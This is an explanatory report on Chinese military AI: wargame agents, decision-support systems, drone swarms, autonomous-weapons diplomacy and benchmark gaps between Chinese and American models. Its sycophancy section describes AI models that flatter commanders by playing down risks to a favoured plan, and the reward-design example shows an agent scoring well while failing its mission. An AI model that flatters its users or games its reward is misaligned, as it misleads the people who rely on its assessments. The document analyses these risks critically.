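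Tactical requests are mostly about targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the RFPs cover the first three, and a few cover damage assessment. Units asked for software to spot camouflaged soldiers, match intelligence reports by target location and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. Most of this software would help locate targets but leave the commander to decide what to do about them.

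One request for proposals asked for software that uses deep reinforcement learning, with feedback from people or other agents, to coordinate autonomous systems. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes the Intelligent Precision Strike System sold by Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. The system uses drone data to model the battlefield, devise strike plans and distribute firing information. Norinco showed it at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow with nine other new combat systems, including one for command and control, according to Defense One (2025). Because companies use airshows to sell weapons, these displays are better evidence of what Norinco offers than of how well it works.

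### How an agent learns from a wargame

A wargame suits reinforcement learning because a computer can play it thousands of times and score every result. The agent follows a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at move t, E is the average over many games, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the agent's only measure of winning, so people have to express the mission in it.

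Suppose the mission is to capture and hold a bridge. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy vehicle destroyed, loses 1 point for each of its own vehicles destroyed, and gets 5 points if it holds the bridge at the end. If we ignore γ for now, three invented plans score as follows.

| Plan | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Own vehicles lost | Chance of holding the bridge | Score if the bridge is worth 5 | Score if it is worth 20 |
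| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault the bridge | 4 | 3 | 80% | 5 | 17 |
| Shell from a distance | 9 | 1 | 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the bridge is worth 5 points, the agent learns to shell from a distance and usually fails the mission. It switches to the assault only if the bridge is worth more than 10 points. If the penalty for its own losses is raised to 3 points per vehicle, with no artillery available and the bridge still worth 5, the assault scores −1 and the agent learns to wait.

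The discount γ can undo a sensible choice of weights. If γ is 0.95 and the bridge reward arrives after 20 moves, 20 points count as only about 7. If the points for vehicles arrive at the start, shelling wins again, by 8.7 to 6.7. These mistakes are easy to spot in a game with three plans, but in a campaign with hundreds of units, the designers may notice only that the agent scores well.

### Wargame agents and the virtual commander

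The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which also makes the Zidong Taichu models, has built wargame agents since at least 2017, when its CASIA-Prophet program beat human players in a national contest. The win showed skill at one game with known rules, but the contest did not test how the program would perform if the rules were wrong or an enemy did something the designers had left out.

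Language models can read unfamiliar reports but have not been trained by playing wargames. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tests them on wargames in which each side sees only part of the board. Its situational awareness tasks require a model to recognize terrain and forces, work out how they relate, and assess the overall threat. This helps show whether a model planned badly or misread the map. By November 2025 the field was established enough for the Chinese Institute of Command and Control to publish a design standard for intelligent wargame systems.

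The best-known research project is the "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Senior engineer Jia Chenxing and colleagues described it in a Chinese journal in May 2024, according to Stephen Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* in the South China Morning Post. They modelled it on the experience, thinking, personality and flaws of human commanders. It has supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the PLA. It has no authority outside the laboratory, because only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilize the armed forces.

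The project solves a shortage of senior commanders for war simulations. The PLA wants to use simulations to test its many plans for conflicts over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Someone has to make top-level decisions when things go wrong in these simulations, but the few senior commanders don't have time for thousands of games, according to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*. Copying human flaws makes sense for this purpose, because a good plan shouldn't depend on a perfect commander. But an AI commander modeled on officers without war experience can't show how those officers would behave in their first real battle.

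The college now also trains its students with AI. In June 2026, officers there faced a simulated surprise attack and used the college's own decision-support system, which has a database of tactics, to reach a decision quickly from reconnaissance reports, according to People's Daily Online's *传承抗大精神，锻造智能化尖兵*. The state outlet's article doesn't say how long the officers took or compare them with officers who worked without the system.

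### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced that a system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. The claim spread widely after Reuters included it in its October 2025 review of Chinese military documents.

The comparison works out to about 5 milliseconds per scenario for the system and about 17 seconds for the human planners. No staff can properly assess a battle plan in 17 seconds, so the scenarios were probably small variations on a few situations, or "assess" meant something much simpler than planning. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 10,000 assessments were right.

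However, software can plausibly generate scenarios quickly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe software that retrieves matching templates, writes the parts of a scenario in parallel and passes them to a language model, which joins them into a complete combat simulation. They report that this was faster than the methods they compared it with and got more of the scenario's elements right. Such software can give planners many more cases to study, but someone still has to judge whether the cases resemble a real war.

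### The "digital chief of staff"

The most detailed claims concern a system from the National University of Defense Technology. Bo Huang and colleagues described it in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders*. The system assists a battalion commander and combines a language model with a constantly updated battlefield map. Its main task is to identify "critical information requirements", the facts a commander most needs but lacks.

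In a simulated amphibious landing, the system detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move. It compared the movement with military doctrine and found no information about the enemy's reserves, which could be preparing an ambush. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that the system then assigned units to find the reserves, while Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* reports that it only recommended sending them. The difference matters because a system that assigns units has taken over part of the commander's job.

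The test involved five military experts with an average of 12 years of service, and its main result was a 43 percent gain in decision speed. Some outlets, such as Focus in Ukraine, report that the AI decided 43 percent faster than people. CW Pakistan and Digi24 report that it let the command team act 43 percent faster than before, which would make this a comparison of people with and without the software. It is also unclear whether decision time fell by 43 percent or speed rose by 43 percent. A decision that normally takes ten minutes would take 5.7 minutes in the first case and 7 minutes in the second.

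Under simulated jamming, the system recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy. This measures how well it retrieves information it has already received, which may be out of date if the enemy has moved. The reported results don't include how many simulated battles the team won, how many troops it lost or how often the commander had to overrule the advice. Five experts are also too few to tell whether a result is typical or due to chance.

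The developers acknowledge that the system relies heavily on past data and has no baseline for a new commander with no record of decisions. They also say they trained it for coastal operations and haven't tested it in cities or mountains.

CW Pakistan describes the system as "reportedly deployed", but the evidence it gives is a simulation and a command platform capable of supporting a battalion. Digi24 credits the South China Morning Post, and the other accounts share so many of the same details that they should all probably count as one source. The newspaper's reports on Chinese military papers call for some caution, because Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* showed that the newspaper had presented simple prompts and answers from another PLA university's paper as military AI experiments.

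### What ordinary units use

AI also has more routine uses in training. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and Mao reported in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, that soldiers in a Rocket Force brigade train against an AI-controlled enemy. Software copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a virtual battlefield, where the enemy can fire digital weapons at them. In one drill, soldiers tried to jam an approaching drone, learned that it had resisted the jamming, and had to shoot it down. The system then showed which teams had reacted slowly. Officers used to score such drills partly by impression, so the system could be an improvement even if the AI never advises anyone in battle.

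Wong writes in *Chinese military unveils new data unit to help naval commanders make decisions* that the navy has formed a data unit, which analysed thousands of data points from an exercise and gave ships a report. Such examples don't measure adoption, and Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that open sources are too patchy to determine how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

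### The rule that a commander decides

PLA publications consistently assign the final decision to a person. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim selected roughly 57,000 about AI, command or party control, then used keyword combinations to find those that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

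| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim concludes that the newspaper repeats this message more often as its enthusiasm for AI grows. But much of the increase comes from the newspaper covering AI more. The share of AI articles that affirm human authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the message became only slightly more common among them. The figures are stronger evidence that the PLA has kept to its position than that it has become more insistent.

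Lim also discusses the limits of keyword counts. They show how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way, but not what each article argues. An article about American rules on keeping a "human in the loop" might be hard to distinguish from one about the PLA's own rules. Since the newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, the counts reflect the PLA's public position rather than what officers believe.

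The position leaves open how much of the planning AI may do. A PLA Daily article on New Year's Eve 2024 favored having humans plan and AI execute, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). Decision-support systems do nearly the reverse, since the software drafts plans and a person approves one. In the articles Lim studied, AI may draft and screen options, and commanders may even delegate limited autonomy to it if they can still intervene. The articles focus mainly on responsibility, on the grounds that only a person can answer for the consequences of a war.

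A commander can therefore have full authority to decide but little influence over the decision. If software generates 200 plans and shows the best three, it has ruled out 197 before the commander sees any. An officer with two minutes to decide and no way to check the scores will probably take the top-ranked plan. It would be easier to judge how much the rule matters if the PLA published how long commanders have to review advice, whether they can see the rejected options and how often they overrule the system.

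### Purged officers and false reports

Lim argues more broadly that Xi Jinping is removing the experienced commanders the rule depends on. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. The commission, which normally has seven members, now has only Xi and a discipline officer who has never led troops in the field. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and 65 more who are missing or possibly purged.

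Lim sees the purges and the investment in AI as two results of Xi's distrust of the army, with AI meant to make up for weak or missing commanders. The timing only partly supports this, since the 2017 national AI plan already called for AI in command, while the RFPs date from 2023 and 2024. The purges may have made decision-support systems more attractive to Xi, but they can't be the original reason for developing those systems.

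Lim's argument about data is more convincing. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a strong reason to overstate a unit's readiness. A decision-support system that uses readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records will take in the false numbers and may recommend an attack with units that can't carry it out. Systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this problem.

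China's military leaders know that false reporting happens. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The PLA Daily also discusses bad data in AI, and published 77 articles on training data and data quality in 2025, up from nine in 2018. But Lim found no article that connected fear of the purges to false reports and then to military AI. This may only be because nobody can publish such an article in the army's newspaper. Officers could still discuss the problem privately or in classified documents.

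### AI that flatters its user

On 9 June 2026, the newspaper PLA Daily warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, as Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. It called this a "severe threat" as generative AI spreads into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train models. People compare answers and reward the ones they prefer, which are often those that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. A commander who favours landing on the northern beach may then receive an assessment that plays down the minefield there and leaves out the southern beach.

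Personalized systems could make this worse. The "digital chief of staff" apparently uses a commander's past decisions as a baseline, since it performs poorly for commanders who have none. This may make its advice more usable, but it could also train the system to recommend whatever the commander usually does. Testers could check whether the system defers to the commander by giving it the same intelligence twice, with the commander favoring a different plan each time, and seeing whether its ranking of the plans changes to match.

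Flattery by the software and false reporting by subordinates would reinforce each other. If subordinates falsely told the commander that their units were ready, the software's output would repeat their figures and support the plan the commander already wanted. To the commander, this would look like two independent confirmations.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

China and the United States have one explicit agreement on the limits of AI in command. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verifying compliance.

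The statement also covers only the decision itself, not AI that detects missile launches, assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends a response. A leader with ten minutes to react to a false warning from such a system is still in control in the statement's sense.

China and the United States agree on little about military AI beyond nuclear weapons. According to *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (Araya and He, 2024), China endorsed an international call to action on responsible military AI in 2023 but did not join a more detailed political declaration proposed by the United States. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States discuss decision-support systems directly with China. They don't expect a binding agreement, but think the talks could produce minimum technical standards and reduce the risk that either side's software misidentifies a signal as an attack.

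## Drone swarms and unmanned vehicles

The PLA's rule that a commander makes the final decision is hardest to apply to a drone swarm, where one person may supervise hundreds of aircraft. Drones in a swarm exchange messages and adjust to one another, instead of each following a pilot's commands or a preset path. Chinese state television has shown several such systems, but nearly all the public information about them comes from the military, their manufacturers or state media.

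### What a swarm decides for itself

Spacing is the simplest task a swarm handles on its own. Each drone keeps a safe distance from its neighbours while staying with the group, so nobody has to steer it.

In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a drone swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. The drones could divide up the work, with each able to switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said the drones coordinate through "autonomous negotiation".

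Most of the legal debate is about the choice of target. An operator can set the mission, launch the drones and watch them, but may not have time to approve every attack. If 50 of 200 drones each identify a target at once, and the operator needs ten seconds to check each one, the last drone waits more than eight minutes. The swarm must either slow down or attack without individual approval. Specialists call a person who approves each attack "in the loop" and one who only watches and can step in "on the loop". A lone operator with 200 drones will usually be on the loop, unless the swarm attacks very few targets.

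Jamming makes control harder still, because an operator whose signals are jammed may be unable to call off an attack. Xiang said the university had tested software that lets drones plan their own routes and keep searching an area despite radio interference. CCTV's description covers only searching under jamming, so it does not show that these drones would also attack without contact with an operator.

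### The hawk and dove simulation

A January 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, reviewed Chinese patents, tenders and research papers on swarms. Its main example comes from Beihang University in Beijing, one of seven universities with especially close ties to the defence industry.

Engineers there simulated a fight between two groups of five drones. They modelled the defenders on hawks, which single out vulnerable prey, and the attackers on doves trying to escape. The defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds, or about one per second, which is too fast for a person to approve each choice.

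The result is much weaker evidence about a real battle, where attackers need not behave like doves. Justin Bradley, an expert on autonomous systems at North Carolina State University, told the newspaper that drones can't yet perceive their surroundings well enough to know where the others are. They depend on radio messages, which an enemy can disrupt, while a simulation can give every drone the correct positions. Drones that track each other with AI would need less radio, but engineers have trouble finding enough training data and combining a self-taught model with a drone's other control software.

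Bradley considered the research a minor advance, though its model of how drones fly was more realistic than those in many animal-inspired studies. Other Chinese teams have drawn on the behavior of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales, with mostly theoretical gains.

Engineers at Beihang University received a patent in April 2024, one of hundreds that China has granted for swarm technology to defence companies and military-linked universities in recent years. Patents show where engineers are putting their effort and that a patent office judged their inventions to be new. They don't show whether the inventions would survive combat, because patent offices don't test for that.

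### Systems China has shown in public

| System | What it is | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm 1 | A truck that launches up to 48 fixed-wing drones | State television footage from 2024; the university test that CCTV reported in January 2026 |
| Atlas | A launch vehicle called Swarm-2, with a command vehicle and a support vehicle | State television footage of a strike at a test range, March 2026 |
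| Jiutian | A large carrier drone meant to release smaller ones | A first flight in December 2025, according to state media |
| "Robot wolves" | Armed four-legged robots | A military parade in September 2025 |
| P60 | A Norinco vehicle for combat support, said to run on DeepSeek | The company's launch of the vehicle in February 2025 |

CCTV said one person could control more than 200 Swarm 1 drones launched from several trucks. Launching that many would take at least five trucks, and the footage showed researchers, rather than a single soldier, monitoring the drones. The number of drones one person can control is also a poor measure of progress. A single pilot in California controlled 50 drones in 2015, and a Chinese state company broke that record a year later, but those drones could do little more than fly together at a set distance.

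*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, wrote in September that an impressively large group of drones isn't necessarily effective in combat. The institute listed five abilities to test instead, including survival and decision-making. State television has not published results that would let outsiders score Swarm 1 on these abilities.

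Footage of the Atlas drone swarm system shows it scouting three similar-looking targets, identifying the command vehicle among them, launching drones and hitting that vehicle, according to Army Recognition (2026). SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports the claim that Atlas did all this on its own. But the shot list for CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) includes an operator, so a person may have approved the strike.

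Picking the right vehicle from three in a single test is weak evidence of good target recognition, because a random guess would succeed a third of the time. The makers also choose what is on the test range. A harder test would include civilian vehicles, decoys the makers had not seen and scenes with no valid target, and the published results would include the failures.

There is less evidence for judging the other three systems. Jiutian's first flight showed that the aircraft can fly but did not establish that it can release a working swarm. The parade showed only that the wolves exist, and their maker, the state-owned China South Industries Group, says it is still working on ways to link them with aerial drones.

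In an October 2025 review of Chinese military AI, Reuters described the P60 as able to carry out support tasks by itself at 50 km per hour. It is unclear what DeepSeek does in the vehicle. Language models are poorly suited to split-second steering, so the model more likely interprets orders or plans tasks while other software drives.

None of this was a test that independent observers watched. The PLA may have run tougher trials in secret, and it is certainly serious about swarms. The CSET researchers who studied its purchasing notices found requirements for swarms that identify, track and attack targets together, The Decoder reports. They also warned that the war in Ukraine has shown that using autonomous drones on a contested battlefield is much harder than developing them.

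### What China would ban

Autonomous weapons are commonly defined as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets after launch could fit that definition. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines.

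China would ban a much smaller group. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, explains its position in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to prohibit weapons that have all five of these traits:

1. They are lethal.
2. They are fully autonomous, and no person can intervene.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
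4. Their effects are indiscriminate.
5. They evolve in ways that people don't control.

The ban covers only weapons that have all the listed traits. It would not cover an armed swarm that picks its own targets and cannot tell soldiers from civilians but has a working stop button, because that swarm has only the first and fourth traits. If the swarm had no stop button and people had no other way to intervene, it would have four traits, but the ban still would not cover it if its software stayed the same after launch.

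China would regulate the remaining weapons by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. Mako argues that a person who merely supervises could often meet this requirement, and that it makes it harder to say who is responsible when a partly autonomous weapon kills civilians. The line also excludes many systems that China is developing.

China would probably give up very little under the proposed ban, because armies have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't stop or predict, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons.

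China defends its approach as balancing humanitarian concerns with legitimate military needs. A working paper by China (2025) calls the convention the most appropriate forum and stresses agreement by consensus. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", and that countries should first agree on how to define the weapons and what the rules would cover.

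This argument is partly right. A treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would not restrain the armies most likely to use such weapons, and negotiators do need some shared definition. But countries usually settle definitions during negotiations. If they must agree on them beforehand, any government that dislikes the likely result can keep the conditions for negotiating from ever being met.

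### The Geneva talks in 2026

China did not vote against either of two UN measures on autonomous weapons. It abstained in November 2025 when a General Assembly committee called for faster work on a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia voted against, Mako reports. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

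An expert group under the convention agreed in September on possible elements of an agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). On the last day, American and Russian diplomats weakened the text by removing a provision for people to check certain AI-selected targets before a strike and requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. Xinhua retold the story in detail without mentioning China's position.

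The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. Any member can block a decision. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and after an all-night session the members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. They have until 2028, and the instrument need not be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

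Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian's account puts more of the blame on Russia and describes the American delegates as seeking a compromise.

The Guardian also lists China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This may be a real change from Beijing's earlier insistence on waiting, which Mako had expected to continue. But "willingness" could mean very little, since the newspaper puts European and NATO states in the same group while reporting that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. The talks failed over whether to negotiate at all, so China never had to say whether it would accept a ban broader than its five traits.

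### How American policy compares

Current American policy is about as vague as China's on how much control a person must have. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every target. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the government had not published one by late September, Xinhua reports.

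The two governments may have moved closer in November, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general, with Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

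Other countries also have large drone programmes. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still only a plan, with a target date of October 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). An internal memo has since set nearer deadlines for the work, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

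China's clearest advantage is manufacturing. Its factories can make a million or more cheap, capable drones a year, while American factories make tens of thousands at much higher prices, according to the Wall Street Journal. The United States has more experience using AI in war, including to select targets in Iran.

Outsiders can also learn more about the problems in American projects than in Chinese ones. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Mako finds that China reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons. The survey is better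 evidence that the United States is open about its projects than that it is cautious with them, and PLA projects could have the same faults without the public knowing.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese military writers increasingly think autonomous systems could outperform humans on specific tactical missions. That prospect is attractive to the PLA because it has so little combat experience.

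Quick decisions at the front conflict with the PLA's habit of asking superiors first. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily writers, citing Ukraine's battlefield information system Delta, warn that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let its officers decide for themselves. If they are right, the PLA might give swarms more freedom to act than it gives the officers who launch them, or it might hold its drones back while it waits for approval and lose much of their speed.

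## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models are behind the best American ones on nearly every broad measure, but estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. The choice of tests explains much of that spread. Chinese models do best on public tests of programming and office work, and worse on unpublished tests and on breaking into software.

### From a score to a number of months

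An analyst takes a Chinese model's score, finds the earliest American model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies this method to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The index puts models from different years on one scale. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the calculation runs as follows:

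1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.
2. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026.
3. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later.
4. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Neither model changed between steps 3 and 4, so a lag means little without its date. The lag also depends on the starting point. Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and the lag counted from then is 53 days.

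The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December. American companies lead because of their closed models. Among models that anyone can download, China is ahead by about three months on Raschka's measure.

Two models rarely get the same score, so analysts also have to decide how to round. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a range instead. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 falls between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days before it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before it. The gap is therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months.

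All these figures measure how long ago American developers reached the level Chinese developers are at now. The time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model has to be forecast, and is usually longer. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 without a general release, about 11 months after its launch. The margin of error runs from about 9 to 14 months.

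### What the main assessments found

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

A later study by Epoch AI, covering January to May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The study found an average gap of four months, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The gap is six months if the open model must have the higher score.

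The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results in May 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It found the model similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro looked similar to models only two months old.

To combine the nine results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

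p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

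CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would have meant a lag of two months or less.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
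| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics scores are so close to 100 that they hardly separate the models. Nearly all of GLM-5.2's deficit comes from the last three rows. CAISI switched off the American models' external safety filters for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

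CAISI has also examined Kimi K3, but only for hacking ability, in a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. It still did better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 ranked first on a popular coding leaderboard the same week, so a single number of months does not describe the gap well.

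The British institute estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

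Artificial Analysis's main index, which is separate from the Progress Index, gives the smallest gaps. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb converted the main index's scores into a lag in months for two of the models CAISI tested, and scaling01 did the same for Kimi K3.

| Model | CAISI's tests | Epoch AI's index | Artificial Analysis's main index | Developer's own claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
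| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | – | 2.2 months | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | – | 3.4 months | 2 months or less (coding) |
| Kimi K3 | hacking only | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months | – |

Artificial Analysis's two indexes give different lags for Kimi K3. Raschka calculated a lag of 95 days with the Progress Index, but about 11 of those days come from using the date the weights were released instead of the launch date.

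CAISI's figures are probably the best guide to general ability. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and keeps some of them secret, so developers can't train for those. But outsiders can't check the secret tests, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against Chinese AI companies. Artificial Analysis's main index is narrower. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of it in July, according to scaling01, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

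### Where the newest models stand

Alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot published a long table of results, which IT之家 reproduces. The table is the developer's own, but it also covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 77.0 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
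| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| ProgramBench (large programming jobs) | 31.5 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | – | 54.4 | 83.0 | 100 | 91.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.1 on about two-thirds of the public tests for which Moonshot gives scores for both models. This fits Raschka's finding that the two are level. Kimi leads or nearly leads on ordinary software work but falls far behind on large programming jobs and scientific tasks. The ExploitBench scores in this comparison are much higher than CAISI's, probably because the test set-ups differed. In a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

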